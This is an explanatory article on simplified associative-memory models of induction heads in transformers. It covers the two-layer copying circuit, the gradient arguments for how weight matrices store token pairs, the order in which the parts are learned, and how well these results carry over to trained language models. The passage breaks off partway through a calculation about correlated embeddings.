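# Simplified associative-memory models of induction heads, and whether their results hold in trained language models

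## The induction head and the simplified model that explains it

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. A transformer predicts text one token at a time (a token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character). If the pair "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This can work even if the pair never appeared in the training data, because the head uses the earlier occurrence in the same text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, traces the name to 2021.

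Researchers are interested in these heads because of in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a new association from its prompt without any change to its weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which induction heads formed at the same point in training as the loss (the measure of prediction error) fell sharply and in-context accuracy rose. The heads are produced by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, and not by a designer. A large model has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow how this happens.

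Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, therefore studied a transformer small enough to analyze one weight matrix at a time. They interpreted each matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of input and output vectors, and tracked which pairs it learned during training. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, later used the same interpretation to study how a two-layer transformer balances information in its prompt against statistics learned in training. The small model gives clear results partly because it omits much of an ordinary transformer, so whether a result carries over depends on which parts were omitted.

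### The circuit on a five-character text

A transformer represents each token with a vector, called its residual stream, which starts as the sum of an embedding of the token and an embedding of its position. Each layer adds to this vector, but only attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the vectors at those positions, transforms the average, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The product of the query and key matrices determines the scores, and therefore where the head attends, while the product of the output and value matrices determines what it writes.

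Take the text "m a b e a", with one character per token. The pattern calls for b next, because b followed the first a. The circuit that finds it has one head in each of two layers. In the first layer a previous-token head gives all its weight to the position just before the current one, and writes that token's embedding, in transformed form, into the current stream. Each character then carries a tag for its predecessor:

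| Position | Stream at the input | Stream after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m, position 1 | m, position 1, tag "after m" |
| 2 | a, position 2 | a, position 2, tag "after m" |
| 3 | b, position 3 | b, position 3, tag "after a" |
| 4 | e, position 4 | e, position 4, tag "after b" |
| 5 | a, position 5 | a, position 5, tag "after e" |

(The head also copies the previous token's position, which does not matter for what follows.) Position 1 has no previous token, so the head can attend only to position 1 itself, and the tag there is wrong. In a long text, this error has little effect.

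In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 compares the plain embedding of a with the tags at all five positions. Only position 3 carries the tag "after a", so the head puts its weight there and copies the plain token, b, in a form that raises the output score of b. The stream at position 5 now holds a, position 5, the tag "after e" and a component that points to b as the next token. At positions 2, 3 and 4, no tag matches the current character, so the head's weights spread over all visible positions and it adds only a faint mixture. Position 1 can again attend only to itself, so the head copies m there.

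The order of the layers matters because, at the input, the stream of b contains no information about the a before it. The first head has to add that information before a comparison between the second a and b can find a match.

The same circuit appears in the weights of a trained network. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, on lists of item-label pairs that ended in a query item whose label the model had to supply. They found that everything in the residual stream fell into four subspaces: the original embeddings, the first head's output, what the second head writes when it copies original embeddings, and what it writes when it copies the first head's output. When they expressed the weights in those directions, a single diagonal or subdiagonal dominated each layer. The first layer attended to the previous position,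 the second matched the query against the token the first had fetched, and the output layer returned the token the second had fetched. The task required only this kind of lookup, and the loss was computed only on the last token. The result therefore shows what the circuit looks like when a model learns it, but gives little evidence of how often it appears in models that must also meet the other demands of real text.

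Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. For each token in the input, the correct output is the token that immediately follows the *most recent* earlier occurrence of the same token, or a blank symbol if there is none. The circuit above is slightly looser. If a had occurred twice before, the tag "after a" would appear at two positions with equal scores, and the head would average what it found at both. This matters only when the two successors differ, because the head then gives them equal weight instead of choosing the later one.

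### A weight matrix as a list of pairs

To explain where the matrices of such a circuit come from, Bietti and colleagues start from a formula for storing associations. Let u_i be a set of input vectors and v_j a set of output vectors, each with d entries. The matrix

W = Σ_ij α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

is a weighted sum of outer products. Each outer product v_j u_iᵀ is itself a d × d matrix which turns the input u_i into the output v_j, and the number α_ij says how strongly W stores that pair. To read the memory, multiply W by u_i and take the inner product of the result with v_j. If the vectors in each set have length one and are exactly perpendicular to one another, all the other pairs drop out, and

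v_jᵀ W u_i = α_ij.

Transformers compute quantities of this form throughout. One example is an attention score, where the key and query vectors act as u and v. Another is the score for a possible next token, where the output embedding acts as v.

The method does not need exactly perpendicular vectors; near-orthogonal embeddings are enough. If each entry of a vector is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1/d, the vector has length close to one, and the inner product of two such vectors has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128. A matrix that stores 65 pairs at strength 1 in 128 dimensions then gives a score of roughly 1 for a correct pair. For a wrong pair it gives noise with a typical size of about 0.14, well below the score for a correct pair. This noise is the sum of two cross terms of size 1/√d and 63 of size 1/d, all with random signs. The calculation assumes that the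 vectors point in unrelated directions, and interference would be greater if similar tokens had similar embeddings.

The other tool is remapping, which multiplies an embedding u by a fixed matrix W₀ whose entries are also Gaussian with variance 1/d. The result W₀u again has length close to one but is nearly orthogonal to u and to all the other embeddings. A randomly initialized matrix does this without any training. The tags in the table above rely on this step. If the previous-token head copied the embedding of a unchanged into the stream of b, that stream would hold the plain embeddings of a and b, with nothing to mark which was the token and which the predecessor. After remapping, "is a" and "comes after a" are different directions, so a later matrix can respond to one and not the other.

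### The bigram task

The training data have to reward in-context copying and also give the model something else to learn. Bietti and colleagues estimated how often each character follows each other one in tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's writing with 65 distinct characters. These frequencies are the global bigrams, next-token statistics that hold in every sequence.

They then generated sequences of 256 tokens in which a few characters serve as trigger tokens. For each sequence, they drew an output token for each trigger, then generated the text one character at a time. After an ordinary character, the next one is drawn from the global bigram table. After a trigger, the next character is always that trigger's output token. For example, x might always follow k in one sequence, and f might always follow it in the next. A fixed table therefore can't predict the output token, and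 a model has to find it from the trigger's earlier appearance in the same sequence. After ordinary characters, the global table gives the best possible prediction.

The task has two versions. With fixed triggers, the same few characters are triggers in every sequence. With random triggers, the procedure also draws new triggers for each sequence, so the model cannot learn in advance which characters will be triggers.

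Before simplifying anything, Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the nonlinear feed-forward blocks that normally follow attention). On the predictions that depend on context, it reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer version reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the two-layer model's induction head was active only for the characters that had served as triggers in training, which suggested that the attention matrix held a list of particular tokens. This observation is a large part of the case for interpreting the matrix as an associative memory.

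Some of the gap between 99% and 95% is probably unavoidable. Suppose the sequence has contained "t o" once, and t comes up again. Either t is a trigger with o as its partner, or an ordinary t happened to precede an o, in which case h is the better guess. One earlier occurrence is not always enough to distinguish the two cases.

The one-layer figure is consistent with a theorem by Sanford and colleagues. For a single attention layer to recall what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The proof uses a sequence in which the query symbol appeared once before, at one of many possible places, with a 0 or a 1 after each place. A single layer scores each of those bits without access to the symbol just before it. Each head passes on one weighted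 average of the bits, and the same averages have to give the right answer wherever the query symbol appeared, so together they must carry about as many bits of information as there are places. Adding an MLP on top does not help, because the proof allows any function at the output. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

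For texts of 256 tokens, though, this bound is too loose to explain the 55%. It requires a product on the order of a hundred, and one head with 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers already has a product of 4,096. The theorem does guarantee that a one-layer model of fixed size fails once texts are long enough, but the 55% reflects only what training found at one modest length.

### The simplified model, matrix by matrix

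The ordinary transformer solves the task, but its embeddings and matrices all change together during training, so it is hard to tell what any one matrix has learned. The simplified model holds most of them fixed. In the notation used here, w_E(k) is the input embedding of token k, w_U(k) is its output embedding, and p_t is the embedding of position t. A superscript on a matrix gives its layer, so W_K² is the second layer's key matrix.

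| Part | Status | Job |
|---|---|---|
| w_E, p, w_U | frozen at random values | represent tokens, positions and possible next tokens |
| W_Q¹, W_Q² | set to the identity | pass the current stream on unchanged as the query |
| W_K¹ | trained | decides where the first head attends |
| W_V¹, W_O¹ | frozen at random values | remap what the first head copies |
| W_K² | trained | decides where the second head attends |
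| W_V² | frozen at random values | remaps what the second head copies |
| W_O² | trained | turns the copied token into a prediction |
| W_F | trained, linear | stores the global bigrams |

With the query matrices out of the way, the attention score between the current position t and an earlier position s is the inner product of W_K x_s with x_t, where x stands for the residual stream. Let w₁(k) = W_O¹ W_V¹ w_E(k) be the remapped embedding of token k, the tag "after k". Three trained matrices then yield an induction head if they take the following values, up to scale:

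W_K¹ = Σ_t p_t p_(t−1)ᵀ, with t running from 2 to the length of the sequence

W_K² = Σ_k w_E(k) w₁(k)ᵀ, with k running over the trigger tokens

W_O² = Σ_k w_U(k) (W_V² w_E(k))ᵀ, with k running over the whole vocabulary

The first memory pairs each position with the next one. Given position 2, it returns the embedding of position 3, which matches almost only the stream at position 3, so every token attends to the one before it. The matrices W_V¹ and W_O¹, which stay frozen throughout training, then write the tag.

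W_K² is a sum of terms, each of which pairs the tag "after k" with the plain embedding of a character k. In the five-character example, position 3 carries the tag "after a". The matrix converts this tag to the plain embedding of a, whose inner product with the stream at position 5 is about 1 because the current token there is a. The sum needs to include only the trigger characters if they are fixed, but every character that could become a trigger if they are random.

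The last memory, W_O², pairs each token, as remapped by W_V², with the same token's output embedding. It therefore copies whichever token the second head attends to, by raising that token's next-token score. The stream at position 3 also contains a position embedding and a tag, but these are nearly orthogonal to everything stored in the memory, so they contribute little.

Training must store the right pairs and also make them strong enough for the softmax to concentrate on the correct position. At strength 1, the correct position gets a score of 1 and the others about 0, so a softmax over 256 positions gives the correct one only about 1% of the weight. Its score has to be about 10 to get 99%.

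W_F separately produces the usual next-token scores from the current token alone. It can do this with the value Σ_ij log π(j|i) w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ, where π(j|i) is the global probability that j follows i. The induction head adds its contribution to these scores. If the global table gives a trigger's usual successor a probability of 40% and the present sequence's output token 0.1%, the induction head has to add about 6 to the output token's score to raise it above the usual successor's.

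Bietti and colleagues use a memory recall score to measure how far training has filled each memory. For a list M of intended pairs (i, j), the score of a matrix W is the share of pairs for which j gives the largest value of v_jᵀ W u_i among all candidate outputs. A score of 1 means that every input retrieves its intended output, while a random W_O² would score about 1 in 65. The score is easy to interpret, but it measures only whether the intended output ranks first, not by how much, so W_K¹ could score 1 while the first head still spread its attention thinly over the whole text. Computing the score also requires knowing beforehand which vectors to test, which is trivial when the embeddings are frozen. Freezing the embeddings also lets Bietti and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that gradient steps store pairs of this kind in the matrices.

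The parts that the model lacks are not idle in every two-layer construction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) builds a two-layer transformer for sequences in which the next token depends on the last several tokens instead of on one. It uses two heads in the first layer, and it also needs either two MLP layers between the attention blocks or layer normalization, a rescaling of vectors to a standard size, in the second. Bietti and colleagues' simplified model has none of these, though they also ran more realistic architectures. Their simplifications are as follows:

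- The input, output and positional embeddings stay frozen at their random initialization. Near-orthogonality, on which all the readouts above rely, holds from the start and training cannot disturb it.
- The query matrices equal the identity, so one key matrix does the work of both. The head can still produce any pattern of scores that a query-key product could. Gradient descent takes a different path, however, because it acts on a single matrix instead of on two factors.
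- The value and output matrices of the first layer, and the value matrix of the second, stay at their random initialization and serve only as remappings.
- Each of the two layers has a single attention head, as wide as the residual stream. Ordinary models have many narrower heads in each layer.
- There is no layer normalization, so the length of a vector in the residual stream feeds directly into attention scores and predictions.
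- A linear feed-forward matrix replaces the nonlinear MLPs.

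## Which assumptions each conclusion depends on

Work on the simplified model has led to five main conclusions, and some depend on far fewer of the model's simplifications than others. An induction head can consist entirely of outer products. Gradient descent stores memories in that form. The model learns the global bigrams before the induction head. Within the induction head, it learns the output matrix before the key matrices. Finally, more varied training data produces copying that generalizes better.

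The conclusions also differ in kind. The first is that some setting of the weights can perform the task. The other four are about learning dynamics, meaning whether gradient descent reaches such a setting and how. A claim about what a particular trained model contains is a third kind, and it requires measurements of that model.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* states that its two-layer construction does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the same solution. It analyzes gradient descent only for a reduced version of the transformer, on sequences in which the next token depends on the one before it. In the later *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to complete repeated pairs. The heads of any two layers could form the circuit, and the random initial weights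 determined which two did. A proof that gradient descent can build the circuit in layers 1 and 2 therefore would not show where it is in a given model.

### Building the circuit from outer products

The construction assumes little beyond near-orthogonal embeddings. It does not depend on freezing or initialization, because it specifies the three matrices directly instead of training them. The same matrices would work in a fully trained model if its embeddings were near-orthogonal.

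It is less clear how close to orthogonal the vectors must be. Bietti and colleagues assume the dimension is large enough that the errors are harmless, and leave a precise bound to later work. Wang and Sato set the inner products of different embeddings to exactly zero. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) reports that other researchers have relaxed this assumption for a single memory, analyzing how correlated embeddings make stored pairs interfere and how a matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions.

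The construction also has a limitation that better embeddings would not remove. A linear memory treats each part of its input separately, so W(u_i + u_j) is always W u_i + W u_j, and the matrix cannot store a separate output for the combination of i and j. Copying works without this ability, but choosing between the copied token and the global table requires it, at least with random triggers, because the right choice depends on the current token and the copied token together. If the triggers are fixed, the designer can leave them out of W_F, but the construction has no such rule for random triggers. In that case it shows that the circuit is possible, but not that the linear model can weigh the two predictions correctly in every case.

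### How gradients store pairs

Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues concerns one matrix W that takes the frozen embedding of a token z and gives each possible next token k the score w_U(k)ᵀ W w_E(z). With cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, the gradient is

∇L(W) = Σ_k E_z[(π̂(k|z) − π(k|z)) w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ].

Here π(k|z) is the true probability that k follows z, π̂(k|z) is the model's current estimate, and E_z is an average over tokens z. The formula comes from multiplying two derivatives and averaging over the data. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of k is the predicted probability of k, minus one if k came next. The derivative of that score with respect to W is the outer product w_U(k) w_E(z)ᵀ.

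Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it strengthens the pair (t, h) whenever the model underestimates the probability that h follows t. Suppose t makes up 7% of a text and h follows it 40% of the time. A model with zero weights gives each of 65 characters a probability of about 1.5%. One step of size η then stores the pair (t, h) with strength 0.07 × (0.40 − 0.015)η, or about 0.027η, and stores the pair of t and a character that never follows it with strength of about −0.001η.

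This lemma requires frozen embeddings. Every training step then adds outer products of the same vectors, so W remains a weighted sum of those products, plus a multiple of its starting value. If the embeddings changed during training, early and late steps would add outer products of different vectors, and the sum would no longer be over one fixed set. The lemma does not require zero initialization, because in high dimension a random starting matrix adds only a little noise to any one score.

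Near-orthogonality matters for reading the stored strengths back from W, but the algebra does not use it. Bietti and colleagues also use it to argue that the predictions match the true probabilities once the gradient reaches zero. A weaker condition would be enough for that argument. If no embedding is a linear combination of the others, a zero gradient forces every coefficient in the formula to be zero. So a model with correlated embeddings could still learn the right predictions, but its matrix would be harder to interpret as a table of pairs.

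In a transformer, a matrix rarely receives one clean embedding, because the residual stream is a sum of several vectors. Lemma 2 covers this case by allowing any input vector x with a correct answer y:

∇L(W) = Σ_k P(y = k) w_U(k) (μ̂_k − μ_k)ᵀ.

The vector μ_k is the average input when the answer is k. The vector μ̂_k is an average over all inputs, weighted by how strongly the model currently predicts k. If the model's weights start at zero and all answers are equally common, μ̂_k is the overall average input. One step then pairs the output embedding of k with the difference between μ_k and this overall average, so anything that is the same on average for every answer cancels.

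Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with the input x = w_E(y) + p_t, where the answer is the token itself and the position t is random. The average position embedding is the same for all answers, so it drops out after a single step. The correct token then gets a score of about η/N, where N is the vocabulary size, and the others get scores of order η/N².

The cancellation requires that the irrelevant part of the input be unrelated to the answer and that the average run over unlimited data, since a finite batch leaves some noise. The second condition seems mild for the output matrix. In a numerical test with five random triggers, Bietti and colleagues found that a one-step estimate could recover the right pairs from tens of thousands of tokens, and that this became easier as the dimension grew. The first condition is more likely to fail on real text, where position and content are often correlated.

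### Global bigrams before the induction head

When Bietti and colleagues trained all the trainable matrices of the simplified model together, the loss on ordinary characters fell quickly in the first iterations, and the predictions from W_F alone came close to the global bigram table. The recall score of W_O² also rose early, but in-context accuracy improved only a little until the recall scores of the key matrices rose too.

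This order is an observation that their theorem does not cover, but Lemma 1 suggests a reason for it. W_F directly receives the embedding of the current token, which is all it needs to learn the global table. The attention heads at first output an average over the whole context, in which the useful token is one among many. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) proves a similar result for a single gradient step on a related task. At initialization, the feed-forward layer's gradient carries much more information than the attention layer's, which is mostly noise unless the sample is very large.

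Once the model has memorized the common pairs, they slow the induction head further. Musat and colleagues analyze a two-layer model in which a fraction f_r of the tokens are too rare to memorize. The other tokens each have a usual partner, but a different token follows them with frequency f_v. When the memorized pairs are fully in place, the average gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

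f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v.

With both fractions at 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the circuit receives about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Only the examples that memorization gets wrong still train the model to use its context. By contrast, if the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient on the circuit grows roughly b-fold.

This theorem assumes exactly orthonormal embeddings, fixed value matrices and gradients over the whole data distribution. The reasoning behind it requires only a short path from the current token to the prediction and global statistics that explain much of the data. Ordinary language models have both, so this is one of the conclusions more likely to apply to them. It would not hold on data without useful global statistics. If every token were rare, the factor would be one and nothing would delay the induction head.

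### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues' main theoretical result is that three gradient steps can produce the whole induction head, one step each on W_O², W_K² and W_K¹, in that order. Their informal statement refers to random initialization, but their derivation starts from zero weights. They argue that random weights would behave similarly in high dimension.

In the first step, both key matrices are zero, so each head attends equally to all visible positions. The input to W_O² is therefore an average of the context. If the answer is k, the context must contain k, because k followed the trigger's first occurrence, while no other token is more common than usual. By Lemma 2, the step pairs k with its own output embedding, at a strength of η/(NT) for a sequence of length T. It also stores an unwanted pair between the tag "after k" and the output k. If the trigger's first occurrence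 is equally likely at any position, this pair is about as strong as the wanted one. Bietti and colleagues expect training to remove the unwanted pair once attention becomes focused. Predictions are still close to random after this step, because the model can only use information about which tokens appear in the context.

The second step trains W_K². The first head still averages, so the key at each position is a mixture of the tags of all tokens so far. The trigger is recent at the output token's position, compared with the end of the text, and its tag is stronger there than on average over the sequence. Because of the first step, attending to that position raises the score of the right answer. The gradient therefore pairs the trigger's tag with the trigger's embedding.

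After that, the second head attends to positions that carry the trigger's tag, but every position from the first trigger onward carries some of it. The third step reduces this spread. If the first head attends only to the previous token, the tag is concentrated on the output token. The gradient on W_K¹ therefore pairs each position with the one before it, though more weakly late in the sequence.

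The derivation uses a much more restricted setting than the experiments:

| Derivation | Experiments by Bietti and colleagues |
|---|---|
| One trigger per sequence | Usually three or five |
| Uniform probabilities for all tokens, triggers and outputs | Shakespeare frequencies for ordinary text and random triggers; mostly uniform outputs |
| Loss only at the trigger's second occurrence, which ends the sequence | Loss at every occurrence from the second on, or at all tokens |
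| No feed-forward matrix | None in the freezing experiment described below; W_F present in joint training |
| Population gradients, which average over all possible data | Batches of 512 new sequences |
| One step on one matrix at a time, from zero | Many steps with momentum, from random values, often on all trainable matrices together |
| Second head: keys from the first head's output only, queries and values from the input embeddings only | Keys, queries and values from the full residual stream |
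| Third step: first head attends by position only and copies tokens only | Full residual stream for both |
| Third step: linearized softmax in the second layer | Ordinary softmax |

The separate inputs remove many of the cross terms that a full residual stream would create. Linearizing the softmax replaces it with a straight-line approximation around equal attention, which is accurate only while the scores are near zero. A working circuit at T = 256 needs a score of about 10, so the theorem describes the direction in which learning starts and relies on a very large step to reach focused attention.

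In a rough calculation with T = 256, N = 65, the unknown constants set to one, and the same step size η for the first two steps, the correct pair in W_K² has a strength of η²/(T³N²). This reaches 10 only when η is above 800,000. The experiments used step sizes of 0.2 or 1 over hundreds of iterations. Small steps can succeed there because the gradient changes as the attention sharpens, which the three-step argument leaves out.

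### Whether the proof applies at the size of the experiment

The second step also depends on how large N is relative to T. In the derivation, up to a common factor, the correct pair in W_K² has a signal of order 1/T, and the error can be of order T/N. The signal is guaranteed to stand out only if T/N is much smaller than 1/T, that is, if N is much larger than T².

For T = 256, T² is 65,536, but the experiments have a vocabulary of 65. Ignoring constants, these numbers give a signal of about 0.004 and an error bound of about 3.9, a thousand times larger. Under the same bound, even a context of 1,000 tokens would require a vocabulary well above a million.

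The large error comes from chance repeats. Apart from the trigger and the first output token, the sequence consists of random tokens, and any given token k appears among them about T/N times. The gradient depends on the difference between the average over sequences whose answer is k and the average over all sequences. Chance repeats add almost the same amount to both averages, so most of their effect should cancel, but the proof adds the two amounts instead of subtracting them. Bietti and colleagues call this bound crude and note that a finer argument could use the similarity between the two averages.

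So the bound does not explain why a model with a 65-character vocabulary learned an induction head, although this is no evidence that the theorem's conclusion is false. A tighter bound might not explain it either. The derivation contains other errors of order 1/N, which must be small compared with signals of order 1/T in both the second and third steps. The vocabulary size N must therefore be much larger than the text length T, but in the experiments T is about four times N. Constants that the proof leaves unspecified could make up for a factor of four more easily than for a factor of a thousand.

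### The output matrix before the key matrices

The better evidence for the order of learning comes from an experiment in which Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix, trained only on output tokens after their first occurrence, and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. They used five random triggers, uniform outputs and 128 dimensions.

Training the key matrices achieved nothing while W_O² was frozen. When only W_O² was trained, it learned the correct pairs even though attention was almost uniform, but accuracy stayed poor. The order in which the two key matrices learned was less strict. W_K² learned more easily with W_K¹ frozen than W_K¹ did with W_K² frozen, and training both together seemed to help.

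The gradient formulas show why starting from zero forces the model to learn W_O² first, then W_K², then W_K¹. The gradient on W_K² measures how much the correct score would rise if the head attended more to one position than to another. If W_O² is zero, attention doesn't affect the scores, so this gradient is exactly zero. The gradient on W_K¹ is likewise zero while W_K² is zero. With random weights the gradients are not zero, but they mostly reflect noise, and the freezing experiment suggests that this noise is not enough for the key matrices to start learning.

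Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, found the same dependence in a different task. Their one-layer, one-head transformer has to decide whether a string contains a certain symbol, and it must learn which symbol from labeled examples. Suitable weights can solve the task to any desired accuracy, but training doesn't always find them. If training starts from uniform attention, takes one step on the attention weights and then updates only the output layer, the error stays above a fixed level for at least one target symbol. This holds for every step size and every starting output layer. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output layer first, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output layer further.

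They also tested a simplified version of the bigram task, with a built-in previous-token head and random initial weights. The table gives the mean test accuracy over 50 runs.

| Training plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.16 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.26 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 1.00 |
| Both layers together | 1.00 |

This supports the output-first order even without zero initialization. The order depends more on the model having a single head. On a task that required two symbols to be present, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads, and training only the attention reached 0.94, about the same as the output-first plan's 0.93. They suggest that some heads happened to start with output weights that favored one of the symbols, which gave their attention a useful gradient from the beginning. A model with many heads may have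 many that start this way, and the order could then matter much less.

### More varied data

Different kinds of variety in the training data have different effects. Bietti and colleagues varied the output tokens, drawing each trigger's output either uniformly from the vocabulary or from the tokens that usually follow that trigger. Models trained on uniform outputs copied well when tested on both kinds of output. Models trained on the usual successors were less accurate when the output was unusual, probably because W_F can often predict the usual successors without the induction head, which leaves the head less to learn from. This result is only empirical and comes from one small task.

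*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the distance between triggers. Its model is trained on sequences that have ℓ random tokens, a trigger and its output, another ℓ random tokens, and the trigger again. Because both random stretches have the same length, the answer is always in the middle of the sequence. The model can learn to copy the middle token, a positional shortcut, or to look for the token after the earlier trigger. Only the second method works when the stretches differ in length.

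After one gradient step on each matrix, the attention weights contain both methods. If ℓ varies, the shortcut is split over many pairs of positions, while every sequence strengthens the same induction memory. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap length ℓ, the balance depends on

R = max_ℓ(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

R is 1 when ℓ is always 3, and about 0.27 when ℓ is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model generalizes to unequal gaps if R is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens, and fails on some sequences if R is above a similar threshold.

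A larger set of possible triggers makes generalization harder, because it divides the induction memory among more tokens without weakening the positional shortcut. Consistent with this, Bietti and colleagues observed that in-context learning is slower with random triggers than with fixed ones. They also found that more triggers *within* a sequence speed it up, probably because the data contain more output tokens to learn from. Advice to "use diverse data" is too general to distinguish these cases.

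The theorem by Kawata and colleagues assumes perfectly orthogonal embeddings, zero initialization and a one-layer model whose input includes the identity of the previous token. They repeated the test in a three-layer transformer with nonlinear feed-forward layers, training all its parameters together. Wider ranges of ℓ again improved generalization, though the change was more gradual. These runs had only one possible trigger, so they support the effect of varied distances but not that of more triggers.

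### When recall scores drift

Even in the simplified model, recall scores are less direct evidence of what a trained model contains than they seem. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the trainable matrices together on random triggers, the recall score of W_O² fell slightly late in training, and the predictions of W_F alone moved away from the global bigram table.

They suggest that W_F had begun to use the part of its input that comes from the induction head. W_F could then help decide whether a repeated pair came from a trigger or from ordinary text. If so, training had divided the computation among the model's parts better than its designers had, and the scores fell because the target no longer described the model correctly. A high recall score is good evidence that a matrix stores the intended pairs, but a falling score could mean either that the model has lost the mechanism or that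 its parts now work together differently. Only a further test, such as an ablation, can distinguish the two.

Comparing the full weights with a theoretical prediction is a stronger test. Muşat and colleagues proved that the weights of their small transformer stay within a family described by 19 numbers, assuming zero initialization, population gradients and data with no preferred direction. They then trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which breaks the population-gradient assumption, and still found the predicted structure in the final weights. This supports a claim about what the weights contain, but only for a model small enough and a task regular enough for theory to predict every matrix.

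## Replacing frozen random token embeddings with learned ones

In the simplified model, the token embeddings are frozen, so the vectors that address each memory don't change during training. An ordinary language model learns its embeddings along with its other weights. Bietti and colleagues froze theirs to avoid the complex nonlinear dynamics that learning representations may involve. They report similar observations with trained embeddings and other standard components. They expect more complex tasks to need embeddings that are more structured and better adapted to the data.

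### What freezing provides

Frozen embeddings keep the vectors for each stored pair fixed, whereas learned embeddings can change after the pair is stored. If training stores the pair (u, v) with strength α and the two embeddings later drift to u′ and v′, the old outer product contributes only α(v′ᵀv)(uᵀu′) to the pair's score. When each new vector has an inner product of 0.7 with the original, about half the strength remains. Training can store the pair again using the new embeddings, but the old term stays in the matrix and links vectors that are no longer the embeddings of any token.

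W_F and the induction head's matrices also share addresses, so when the embeddings are learned, an update that improves the bigram predictions changes the addresses the induction head uses.

Freezing the embeddings also makes training a single matrix a convex problem. Each score w_U(k)ᵀ W w_E(z) is linear in W, so the cross-entropy loss has no poor local minima, and gradient descent with a suitable step size can get close to the lowest possible loss. This holds only for one matrix at a time, because the whole simplified model is nonlinear in its parameters even with frozen embeddings.

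With learned embeddings, even the single-matrix problem is no longer convex. Reversing the sign of every input and output embedding leaves all the scores unchanged, so the loss is the same. Halfway between the two settings, every embedding is zero and the model gives all tokens the same probability. If the original embeddings predict better than this uniform guess, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex loss.

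The scores also no longer show whether an association is stored in W or in the embeddings. For any invertible matrix A, multiplying every input embedding by A and replacing W with WA⁻¹ gives the same predictions but can move an association from W into the embeddings.

Gradient descent has a reason to move it there. By the same derivation as Lemma 1, one step of size η changes the embedding of token z by

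η P(z) Σ_k (π(k|z) − π̂(k|z)) Wᵀ w_U(k),

where P(z) is the frequency of z. Tokens with similar successors receive similar updates. In English text, for example, u usually follows both q and Q, so both embeddings move toward Wᵀ w_U(u) and become more alike. The embeddings start out near-orthogonal, but nothing in this formula keeps them so.

### How much stored pairs interfere

Take a matrix W = Σ_k v_k u_kᵀ that stores N pairs with strength 1, using independent Gaussian embeddings whose entries have variance 1/d. The score of output j for input i is

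v_jᵀ W u_i = Σ_k (v_jᵀ v_k)(u_kᵀ u_i).

If j is a wrong output, every term is noise. The term with k = i is close to v_jᵀ v_i, because u_i has a length of about one, and its variance is 1/d. The term with k = j is close to u_jᵀ u_i and has the same variance. Each of the other N − 2 terms is a product of two independent inner products and has variance 1/d². The terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add up to about

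2/d + N/d².

For the simplified model's 128 dimensions and 65 characters, the variance is 0.0196, so the typical noise is 0.14, as calculated earlier. But retrieval depends on the highest of the 64 wrong scores. The largest of n independent Gaussian values is about √(2 ln n) times their spread, which gives a highest wrong score of about 0.40. This formula is a little high for so few values, and the average maximum is nearer 0.33. The correct score averages 1, with a spread of about 0.19 that comes mostly from small differences in the lengths of the vectors, so an input almost always retrieves its intended output.

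For a larger example, take d = 4,096 and N = 128,000, round numbers in the range that openly released language models use.

| | Simplified model | Larger example |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 128 | 4,096 |
| Stored pairs N | 65 | 128,000 |
| 2/d | 0.0156 | 0.0005 |
| N/d² | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |
| Spread of a wrong score | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Strongest competitor, roughly | 0.40 | 0.44 |

So random embeddings would still work at this size, with almost the same margin, but most of the noise comes from a different source. In the simplified model, about 80% of the variance comes from the chance similarity between the two tokens being compared (2/d). In the larger example, 94% comes from the combined small responses of all the other pairs (N/d²). An experiment with 65 characters is therefore a weak test of interference in a full vocabulary.

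Larger weights do not improve the margin, because the noise grows with the signal. In a text of 256 tokens, the second head needs a score of about 10. At that score, the noise has a spread of 1.4, and the correct position gets about 97% of the attention instead of the 99% it would get without noise.

### What correlation does to the estimate

The calculation depends on random signs that mostly cancel. Suppose instead that some tokens form groups, such as different spellings of one word. Within a group, any two input embeddings have inner product ρ_u and any two output embeddings have inner product ρ_v, while different groups are orthogonal. If i and j belong to the same group of m tokens, then, apart from random noise,

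correct score = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_u ρ_v

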